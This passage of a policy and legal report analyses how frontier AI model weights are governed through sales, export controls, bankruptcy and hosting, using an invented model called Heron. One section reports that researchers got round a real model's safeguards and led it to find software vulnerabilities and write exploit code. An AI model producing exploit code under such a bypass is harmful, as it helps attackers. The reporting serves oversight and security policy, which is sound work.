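The share sale is simple because the company that trained Heron still exists and still owns it. In New York, Corrie would have to renew its statement because its list of owners had changed, even though Heron had not changed hands.

In a merger, the surviving company normally takes over the obligations of the one it absorbs. Fenwick could still argue that it is not a person who "has trained" a frontier model, since New York's definition does not mention successors. A court would probably reject that argument, because otherwise a developer could escape the law by merging into a company that had never trained a model. The parties can remove the doubt by making Corrie the surviving company.

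The asset sale is the weak point in all three states. A buyer like Fenwick may prefer it because it leaves behind Corrie's debts and lawsuits. Fenwick might therefore avoid the safety duties without having planned to.

### Duties for the trainer or the holder

There are good reasons to make the trainer responsible. Corrie trained Heron, so it knows what data it used, which dangerous abilities its tests found and which safeguards failed. A regulator can identify the trainer from computing records without finding every copy of the model. If the duties stay with Corrie after a sale, it cannot get rid of them by selling Heron to a shell company, and it has a reason to choose a careful buyer.

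But Corrie cannot fix a weak password on Fenwick's servers or cut off one of Fenwick's customers. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told Hochul in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) that the original RAISE Act would "misplace liability on developers". The objection was to the bill in general, but it is much stronger after a sale, when the developer has lost control of the files or may have closed down, than while the developer still runs its own model.

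Making every holder fully responsible would create other problems. Stonebridge or the safety contractor might have to publish a framework for managing the risks of a model that it did not train and does not offer to customers. Some holders would also lack information they needed, such as test results that they would have to summarise but never received from the developer.

Dividing the duties according to what each company can do would make more sense. Corrie would have to give Fenwick its test results and remain responsible for any copies it kept. Fenwick, as the owner, would take on security, incident reports and the disclosure statement. Hosts would have narrower security duties for the machines they control. Corrie's duties for the model it sold would end only when Fenwick filed its own statement, so Corrie would have a reason to make sure Fenwick did. To deal with empty companies, the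 law could also require the buyer to show it has the staff and money to protect the weights.

New York's office could introduce part of this scheme by requiring sellers to name the buyer and list any copies they are keeping. It can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but it probably cannot make Fenwick count as a frontier developer, because the legislature defined that term. From January 2028, the office must produce an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, and it could recommend a new transfer clause there.

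Until the law changes, a seller can bind itself through its own framework. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but this does not cover an agreed sale, which is authorised. Corrie could add a promise to sell its models only to buyers that accept equivalent security and agree to impose the same condition on any later buyer. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the promise would have some legal force. However, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so Corrie could drop the promise and complete the sale the next day, weeks before it had to disclose the change.

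## Government review of sales and transfers abroad

The gaps in state law would matter less if a government reviewed every sale of a frontier model in advance. Several governments can block such a sale, but most of their reviews depend on who is buying a company and cover the weights only indirectly. Export controls apply more directly to weights because they cover the movement of technology, even without a sale.

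### Reviews of foreign buyers and of competition

If Tamarack, an invented Canadian company, wants to acquire Heron, it may need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews deals that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. It also reviews some smaller investments, such as those that give a foreign investor access to private technical information about a critical technology. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president, who can block or reverse it.

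If Tamarack buys Corrie, CFIUS can ask who will have access to Heron and might insist that the files stay on American servers. If Tamarack buys only Heron, CFIUS has to decide whether what it bought amounts to a US business. Heron together with its engineers, customers and server contracts probably would. Two terabytes of files alone might not, and a non-exclusive licence is even less likely to.

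Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, assessed federal powers that might help the government track and license frontier models. They listed CFIUS as relevant to hardware and to the creation of models, but not to the spread of finished models. They doubted that the government would use it directly for this kind of oversight.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review the purchase of an asset as well as a company, whether or not the buyer is foreign. The Act's definition of an asset includes information and techniques of economic value, such as trade secrets, algorithms and software, so model weights should be covered. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, so a licence can qualify for review even when the seller keeps ownership.

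The Act covers an asset outside the UK only if it has some connection with the country. It could cover Heron on a server in Ohio, for example, if Corrie used the model to serve British customers. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive areas, which include some kinds of AI, but notification is voluntary for assets and licences. Ministers can call in a deal for an asset or licence within six months of learning about it, up to five years after completion, but they may never learn about a private licence for one set of weights.

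Competition authorities ask whether a deal would harm customers by reducing competition. In the US, companies must report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them, but they normally don't have to report non-exclusive licences. A buyer with a small market share could easily pass a competition review despite having poor security.

The table compares these reviews with US export control for four possible deals, assuming that Corrie is an American company with some British customers.

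| Deal | CFIUS | UK Act | Merger control | US export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack buys Corrie | Can review | Can review | Reviews if large enough | Applies if foreign staff get the weights or files go abroad |
| Tamarack buys only Heron | Can review if the assets amount to a business | Can review | Reviews if large enough | Applies to delivery abroad |
| Tamarack takes a non-exclusive licence and receives the files | Probably cannot review | Can review | Usually no advance report | Applies to delivery abroad |
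| Fenwick, an American company, buys Heron | No foreign buyer to review | Can review | Reviews if large enough | Does not apply if files and access stay with US persons in the country |

### What a domestic sale escapes

A sale to a US buyer that keeps the weights in the country, shown in the last row, is the easiest way for a model to change hands without a US security review. CFIUS has no foreign buyer to examine, and a transfer between two servers in Ohio is not an export. A competition authority may see the deal, but only if it is big enough. If Corrie were short of money and sold Heron for $50 million, the sale would be too small to report under US rules.

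The UK government could review that sale because Heron has British customers. It would therefore have a clearer power than CFIUS to examine a deal between two American companies, if it heard about the deal in time.

CFIUS might get another chance to review if Fenwick later sold itself to Tamarack. By then, Fenwick might have made a dozen fine-tuned versions and given copies to several contractors. The review would have to start with an inventory that nobody required at the original sale.

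### How weights became a controlled export, and stopped being one

Under US law, a company exports technology when it sends the technology out of the country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. Ownership does not have to change, so Fenwick would be exporting Heron if it copied the model to its own server in Dublin.

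A company can also make a "deemed export" without sending anything across a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release, so giving an engineer on a work visa the key to Heron could count as an export.

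Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added item 4E091 to the list of controlled technologies. The item covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, describes the rule as requiring authorisation for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of these weights. Under the rule, Corrie would have needed a licence to send Heron to Tamarack unless the transfer qualified for an exception.

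Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO found a year later that the rule was still legally in force, because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to remove it. Commerce had only announced a plan, though the Harvard Law Review essay treats the announcement as the end of the rule.

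Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and removes 4E091 and a related control on foreign-made weights. Most of the new rule concerns chips and remote access to them.

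With 4E091 removed, frontier weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. This probably weakens CFIUS too, because its definition of critical technology relies heavily on that list. But Commerce can still require a licence for a transfer because of the destination, recipient or intended use, and sanctions can block a deal entirely.

The 18 months between the announcement and the formal repeal also left some uncertainty about past exports. While the old rule was still in force, the law firm Pillsbury warned that companies could face some risk for exports made after the announcement, since the government has five years to bring a case. Enforcement seems unlikely because Commerce told companies it would not enforce the rule. A buyer could still ask Corrie for a list of foreign transfers between 15 May 2025 and 19 November 2026. If Corrie has kept its access log properly, producing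 the list should take little work.

### The June 2026 directive

Commerce can also restrict a technology that isn't on the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In June 2026, Commerce used one to restrict two of Anthropic's models for foreign nationals everywhere.

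Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered access by foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could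 not reliably check customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios that the model had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

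The letter relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter named China and Russia among the countries of concern.

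The second power concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, which made it an awkward basis for a worldwide restriction. The order applied equally to a Canadian customer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as exporting it. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or code. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress at the time would have given BIS express authority over remote access, which suggests its existing authority may not have been enough.

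Commerce might reply that customers can use a model's answers to train an imitation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reverse-engineering a computer program. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't bring the program under the rule, it is hard to see why a customer's access to Fable 5 should fall under it.

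This objection does not apply to Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly. They receive the technology itself, so Commerce had a stronger argument for treating their access as an export. It would still have had to justify applying a military-intelligence rule to employees from every foreign country.

### How Commerce lifted the restrictions

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not give the same exemption for Fable 5.

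That distinction works for two online services but is difficult to apply to stored weights. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a foreign engineer might have been allowed to work on a set of files for one product but not the other. Anthropic would have needed records of which products used each copy and who had access to it. A register of copies organised only by product name could have listed the same files twice, with different restrictions.

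On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The withdrawal also covered deemed exports, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards for testing.

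No court ruled on the order, so Commerce could try to use the same powers again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In the 26 June letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

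### A buyer with foreign staff

Suppose Fenwick has 20 people who can access Heron's weights, and seven of them are foreign nationals, four in Texas and three in Dublin. If Commerce sent Fenwick a letter like the one Anthropic received, Fenwick would have to remove those seven people's access immediately. The other 13 could keep Heron running only if they had the right skills and credentials. If opening the files required a second person's approval and the only approvers were among the three in Dublin, nobody could authorise a repair.

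Fenwick can prepare by recording each person's export status alongside their access permissions. It should keep this information out of the general log, because most staff don't need to see it. It could then practise removing the seven accounts without stopping the service. The exercise should include any automated accounts that foreign staff control.

The same letter would create a bigger problem for Tamarack, whose entire staff might be foreign. Tamarack could own Heron and have a valid contract for the servers, but still need a licence before any of its engineers could handle the weights. It could ask Corrie to run Heron temporarily, but if the letter also covered remote use, Tamarack's employees still could not use the model. The purchase contract should specify who pays while Tamarack waits for a licence and whether Tamarack can cancel.

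Commerce sends "is informed" letters privately, so buyers can't rely on public records to find these restrictions. Before signing, Fenwick should ask Corrie to disclose any letter about Heron. After an asset sale, Fenwick might argue that a letter addressed to Corrie did not bind it, but exporting the weights on that basis would be risky, and Commerce could remove the argument by sending Fenwick its own letter.

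Mayer Brown suggests that the Anthropic letter might be a narrower response to the offensive cyber abilities of two models. If so, most buyers would face little change. But a broad reading could affect foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems, even if they never download the weights. A buyer's access plan should allow for both readings until Commerce or a court settles the question.

### Meta, Manus and the problem of undoing a transfer

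The US restricted Anthropic's models before any sale of the company or its weights, whereas China tried to reverse Meta's acquisition of Manus after the deal was complete. Manus did not develop frontier weights. Its main product is an agent that can carry out tasks such as market research and writing code. The case is still useful because Meta had already begun to absorb Manus's technology.

Meta announced its $2 billion purchase of Manus in December 2025 and completed it early in 2026, according to The Decoder. On 27 April, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. It is uncommon for Chinese regulators to reverse completed deals, according to Quartz (2026). Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign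 acquisition in China's AI sector under investment security rules that took effect in 2021.

Manus started in China and later moved to Singapore, but the move did not protect the deal. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests it was looking at the Chinese business behind the corporate structure. A similar approach to weights might give a government a claim over a model trained on its territory, even if the developer later moved its legal headquarters abroad and sold the weights from there.

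The NDRC's order was a single sentence with no explanation. Meta could comply with the financial part by selling Manus or returning it to its earlier investors, which The Decoder described as the most likely outcomes. The technology was harder to separate because Meta had integrated it into its products. Even if new owners received every share in Manus, Meta's engineers could still keep what they had learned and, unless someone checked, some of the code.

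The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the Chinese authorities had also barred two co-founders from leaving China since March. The travel ban could pressure the parties to cancel the deal, but it could not remove software from Meta's servers.

Reversing a sale of frontier weights would be harder still. If a government ordered Tamarack to return Heron, Tamarack would have to delete every copy and fine-tuned version it had made, including those its contractors held. If it kept a heavily modified version, a fingerprint test might not detect it.

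It would be easier to limit the spread of the weights while a review was still possible. Tamarack could keep Heron on a few isolated servers, postpone any fine-tuning and avoid merging it with other models. Few companies would accept those limits for the five years in which UK ministers can call in a deal. If Tamarack notified the UK government voluntarily, it would usually get an answer much sooner, while it still had only a few copies to delete.

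## What happens to weights when a developer becomes insolvent

A solvent company can delay a sale until a government has reviewed it and the company's engineers have found every copy of the model, but an insolvent company may run out of money before then. US bankruptcy law quickly puts someone in control of an insolvent company's assets, but it does so to pay creditors, and the Bankruptcy Code has no rules specifically for model weights.

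### Who takes control of the files, keys and logs

Suppose Corrie never sells Heron and files for bankruptcy with the 49 copies its search found. Almost everything it owns then becomes part of a legal pool called the estate. The estate includes Corrie's disks and its rights in Heron, but not Stonebridge's servers. An automatic stay prevents creditors from seizing these assets, although regulators can still enforce safety laws.

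In a Chapter 11 case, the managers normally stay in charge while they reorganise or sell the business. In a Chapter 7 case, which closes the business down, a trustee takes over, usually a lawyer or accountant who has never seen the company's systems. Corrie must give the trustee its property and records, and a court can order outsiders to hand over recorded information about that property. The trustee could therefore demand Stonebridge's access logs as well as Corrie's own. But a court order cannot recover a key if the only copy was on a laptop that a departing engineer wiped.

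The standard form for listing a bankrupt company's assets has a line for trade secrets and a question about whether customer records contain personal information. It does not require details of how many copies of a trade secret exist or who can open them, so Corrie could list Heron on a single line. A trustee who wants to protect the weights should get the copy register, save the logs outside Corrie's systems and secure the keys before closing anyone's account, because closing an administrator's account first could lock everyone out.

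### Who pays for security

The necessary costs of preserving an estate rank ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. A trustee could use this rule to hire two of Corrie's former engineers to guard Heron, which would cost $300,000 for six months at an assumed $25,000 a month each. But if a lender has a claim over all the estate's cash, the trustee may have none free to pay them.

Section 506(c) of the Bankruptcy Code partly addresses this problem by letting the trustee charge a secured lender for the reasonable costs of preserving its collateral, to the extent that the lender benefits. If Corrie had borrowed $40 million against Heron and the model sold for $30 million, the trustee could take the $300,000 out of the lender's share. If nobody bought Heron, the lender would have gained nothing and the estate would have to pay. Lenders that finance a Chapter 11 case also often insist that the company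 waive this right.

A trustee has a financial reason to prevent a leak before a sale, because few buyers would pay for weights that anyone could download. That reason disappears once it is clear that nobody will buy the model, even though a thief could still misuse it.

### What lenders and licensees can keep

Lenders can take security over trade secrets as well as over chips. After Corrie files for bankruptcy, its lender cannot simply take Heron, but it can usually bid the debt in place of cash when the court sells the model. The lender could beat an AI company's cash offer of $30 million by bidding more than $30 million of its $40 million loan. It would then own a frontier model, perhaps without employing any engineers, and the state laws on frontier developers would probably place no duties on it.

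A trustee can reject a contract that burdens the estate, but section 365(n) lets a company that licensed intellectual property from the bankrupt firm keep its rights. Trade secrets count as intellectual property under this section, so it should cover weights that Corrie has kept secret. A licensee with three years left could keep using its copy of Heron for that time if it continued to pay royalties, but it could not make the trustee supply updates or security fixes.

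A buyer of Heron may therefore have to accept that a licensee will keep a copy, possibly with old software around it. Customers who only use Heron over the internet are in a weaker position. The hospital whose version runs on a Stonebridge server may have a service contract but no licence to the weights, in which case section 365(n) would not help it.

### How a court-approved sale works

Section 363 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (*Use, Sale, or Lease of Property*) allows a trustee to sell assets outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. The company often first chooses a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. Other bidders can then compete at an auction, and a judge decides whether to approve the result. The buyer can take the assets free of earlier debts and claims (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Auction Theory Panel*, 2025).

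That clears the legal title but doesn't remove leftover copies. Goodwin's *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales* (2024) warns that buyers take the assets "as-is, where-is", with few warranties and no indemnity after closing. If Fenwick bought Heron this way, it would lose much of the protection it could negotiate in an ordinary handover. A deletion certificate from Corrie would also be worth less, because Corrie might soon cease to exist. Fenwick could ask the judge to require the deletion of every listed copy in the sale order and to hold back part of the price until the trustee had deleted them.

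### 23andMe and the privacy ombudsman

The bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe is the nearest precedent for selling sensitive data in this way. 23andMe filed in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The drug company Regeneron first led the bidding at $256 million, according to MedTech Dive. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit headed by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won with $305 million.

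Five states objected that 23andMe had not asked each of their residents for consent, and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman also raised concerns. Judge Brian Walsh still approved the sale on 27 June, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025) reports. The parties had arranged it as a transfer of equity, and Walsh wrote that it involved a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). The buyer, TTAM, promised better privacy policies and continued to let customers delete their data. A federal appeals court refused California's request to halt the deal, which closed in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*.

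If Corrie put Heron into a new subsidiary and Fenwick bought the subsidiary's shares, the company holding the weights would never have trained anything. The state laws therefore might not apply to it, just as they might not apply to a buyer of the files alone.

The ombudsman is also of little use for weights. Section 363 requires one when a company wants to sell personal information in breach of its privacy policy. The U.S. Code's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020) limits the role to helping the court consider the sale or lease of that information. Heron's weights are not a set of personal records, though an ombudsman might take an interest if the model could reproduce customers' details from its training data. Even then, the ombudsman would be assessing privacy, not the risk of theft or misuse.

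A judge could adapt the conditions from an older privacy case to the sale of weights. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission agreed that the failed toy retailer Toysmart could sell its customer list only as part of its whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that accepted its privacy promises. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes these conditions as a template still in use. The equivalent for Heron would be a sale to a buyer that took on the security staff and accepted Corrie's security rules. Toysmart never sold the list. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have it destroyed, and a government or a rival developer could similarly offer to pay a trustee to destroy the weights of a dangerous model.

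### Character.AI's models at auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, and its auction shows that a bankruptcy sale can include models. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for the chatbot platform was to receive the brand, the apps and the "AI models". The company has not said whether any of these models exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Both sales still needed the judge's approval when Character.AI announced them on 2 December.

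The winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was less than three weeks old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the winner's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required disclosure. The order helped identify who would control the models, but it did not test whether the new owner could protect them.

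Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including most of the people who knew its systems, had already moved to Disney. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions a transition services agreement that Character.AI and Disney signed 24 days before the filing. If former employees were still running Character.AI's systems under that agreement, Disney's staff could have had access to weights that Disney had not bought. The public announcements do not list the copies of the weights, the key holders or the files that Disney's licence covers.

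There was little time to make such a list. The auction took place 50 days after the filing, and the company planned to complete both sales by the end of December. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so 80 days of losses at that rate would have equalled most of the platform's cash price.

Privacy received much more attention than security. The court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman because Character.AI's privacy policy was ambiguous about selling personal data, as Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains. The ombudsman's role is probably narrower than North Carolina's attorney general suggested. The attorney general said that the review would also cover sales of "AI-related assets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). However, Sullivan (2026),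 in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, reports that the judge chose the company's narrower order over a broader one from the states, and even North Carolina described the ombudsman's advice as being about consumer privacy.

The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. But if Character.AI trained any of its models on their conversations, the buyer could still receive traces of those conversations in the weights.

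### When a trustee can abandon a model

If nobody wants Heron, section 554 lets the trustee abandon it as burdensome or of little value to the estate. Abandoned property normally goes back to the bankrupt company, which by then may have no staff, money or office. A backup that Corrie never listed would legally stay in the estate even after the case closed, but no trustee would be left to look after it.

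The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. Its trustee abandoned the site, removed the round-the-clock guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

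A trustee who stopped paying for Heron's security would be acting much like the one who dismissed Quanta's guards. But a state could rely on *Midlantic* only if the abandonment violated a safety law. If Corrie's revenue had fallen below $500 million, its main duties under the New York and California laws might already have ended. The Court also limited its exception to laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm" and excluded speculative future violations. Oil leaking from a drum meets that test more easily than the risk that somebody might steal encrypted files.

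Heron would be much cheaper to make safe than Quanta's oil. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning up Quanta's site, whereas a trustee with a complete register could destroy the keys and wipe the disks in a few days. A judge might therefore order deletion as a condition of abandonment without deciding whether *Midlantic* applied.

### Sending records away and setting money aside

US firearms law requires a licensed dealer that closes for good to send its records to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives within 30 days, so that investigators can still trace guns. If another licensed dealer takes over the business, the records go to that dealer instead.

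A similar rule could require a closing developer to send its copy register, access log and file hashes to a regulator. But while a gun shop's owner can post a few boxes of records after closing, Corrie's engineers might leave before anyone sends the register. It would be safer for the developer to deposit encrypted copies of these records regularly while it is still operating.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear operators to show in advance that they can pay for decommissioning, for example through a prepaid fund, a fund built up over time or a guarantee. The operator does not control the funds, which helps to keep the money available if the operator fails.

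Corrie would need far less. The two engineers would cost $300,000, and another $100,000 might pay for storage and legal work. The total of $400,000 is 0.1% of annual revenue of $400 million. That money would be enough to find, secure and delete the weights, but not to keep Heron running for customers. Neither New York's nor California's frontier law requires such a fund.

### Escrow of weights or keys

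Section 365(n) supports escrow for a licensee that depends on Heron, because it bars a trustee from interfering with the licensee's contractual right to obtain the intellectual property from a third party. The contract should require the escrow agent to release the files if Corrie stops performing its obligations. A release triggered only by the bankruptcy filing is easier to challenge, since the Bankruptcy Code often overrides clauses that penalise a company for filing.

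The trustee's more urgent problem may be a missing decryption key. An escrow agent could hold keys instead of usable weights, which would reduce the risk that comes with adding another holder.

| What the agent holds | Could the agent run Heron alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and key | Yes, with suitable hardware | A fiftieth copy that a thief could use |
| Encrypted weights without the key | No | Useless if Corrie loses the key |
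| Key without the weights | No, unless it obtains a copy | Useless if the host wipes every copy |
| One of three shares of the key | No, even with a copy | Two of the three share-holders must cooperate |

The last arrangement uses secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, suppose the key is 7. Corrie picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three shares are 10, 2 and 5. Anyone with the first two can double the first and subtract the second to get 18, then divide by 11 and take the remainder, which is the key, 7. One share alone is compatible with every possible key from 0 to 10. Real keys use much larger numbers.

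Corrie could keep one share and give the other two to an escrow agent and an auditor. If Corrie failed, its trustee would take over its share and need only one of the others to open the archive. An engineer who left with Corrie's share could not open the archive alone. But splitting the key does not protect a running server, because the server needs the whole key to load the weights. Corrie also has to distribute new shares whenever it changes the key, because the old ones will no longer open the files.

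## Weights on rented, hosted and government machines

Stonebridge owns the servers that hold 44 of Heron's 49 copies, so Corrie has to know who else can reach those machines. Who can reach a copy depends on whether Corrie runs the rented servers itself, lets a cloud company run the model, or installs Heron on a customer's own network.

### Who can read the files, hold the keys and see the logs

Corrie rents machines from Stonebridge, installs its own software on them and controls the keys. Corrie logs every program that reads the weights, while Stonebridge records who enters the building and which disks its technicians replace. An investigator looking for a missing copy would need both sets of records.

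A developer can instead deliver its model to a cloud company that sells access to it. According to Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock service, which works this way, Amazon copies a supplier's software into accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates. Suppliers have no access to those accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' questions and answers. This protects customers' privacy but prevents suppliers from counting the copies. If Corrie offered Heron through Bedrock, its register could reliably list only the copy it delivered, and Amazon would have to supply the other entries. Even if the cloud company keeps audit logs, as Anthropic requires of its partners, a developer can use them only if its contract gives it the right to see them.

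Some customers, such as military agencies, want a model on a network isolated from the internet. Once it is installed, the customer's administrators control everything.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights? | Who holds the keys? | Who sees the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers that the developer runs | Developer, and the host's administrators unless the hardware stops them | Usually the developer | Developer sees use of the files; host sees building entry and hardware changes |
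| Cloud service that hosts the model | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company; each customer sees its own use |
| Customer's isolated network | Customer's administrators | Customer | Customer |

Some projects combine these arrangements. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run CoreWeave's commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work. A developer whose model ran there might have to ask two contractors and a government agency for the logs, and its staff might need security clearances to read them.

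### Renting from a competitor

Stonebridge has never trained a model, so it would have little use for a stolen copy of Heron. A host that develops its own models could run the weights on spare machines and study them. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation when a model runs, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX is a host of this kind because it owns xAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

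Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would continue to use another supercomputer, Colossus 2, which suggested that the two developers would work at separate sites. Two weeks later, SpaceX stated in its share-offering prospectus that Anthropic's contracts covered both sites and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 to serve Claude subscribers, so servers there have to load the weights of Claude models. The announcement does not give the number of copies or identify who holds the keys. SpaceX has a strong financial reason to protect the files. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion under the agreements, and that Bloomberg had identified it as the customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That incentive would not necessarily deter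 a technician who had a grudge or had been bribed.

The arrangement is no longer unusual. In June 2026 another developer, Reflection AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). SpaceX could therefore have the weights of three competing developers, itself included, on its machines. Anthropic also has large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop their own models.

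### How confidential computing keeps the host out

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to stop Stonebridge's administrators from reading Heron while a server is running it. It relies on attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running, which another party can check. For Heron, the process would work like this:

1. Corrie encrypts the weights and sends them to Stonebridge. The key stays on a key server in Corrie's own building.
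2. A Stonebridge server starts in a protected mode. Its main processor encrypts the memory that Corrie's software will use, with a key that never leaves the chip, and its GPUs block outside access to their own memory.
3. The hardware hashes each piece of software as it loads.
4. Corrie's key server sends the machine a random number. The processor returns an attestation containing that number, the combined hash of the software and a new public key. It signs all three with a private key that traces back to the chip maker. The GPUs provide attestations of their own.
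5. Corrie checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. If everything matches, it encrypts Heron's key with the new public key and sends it.
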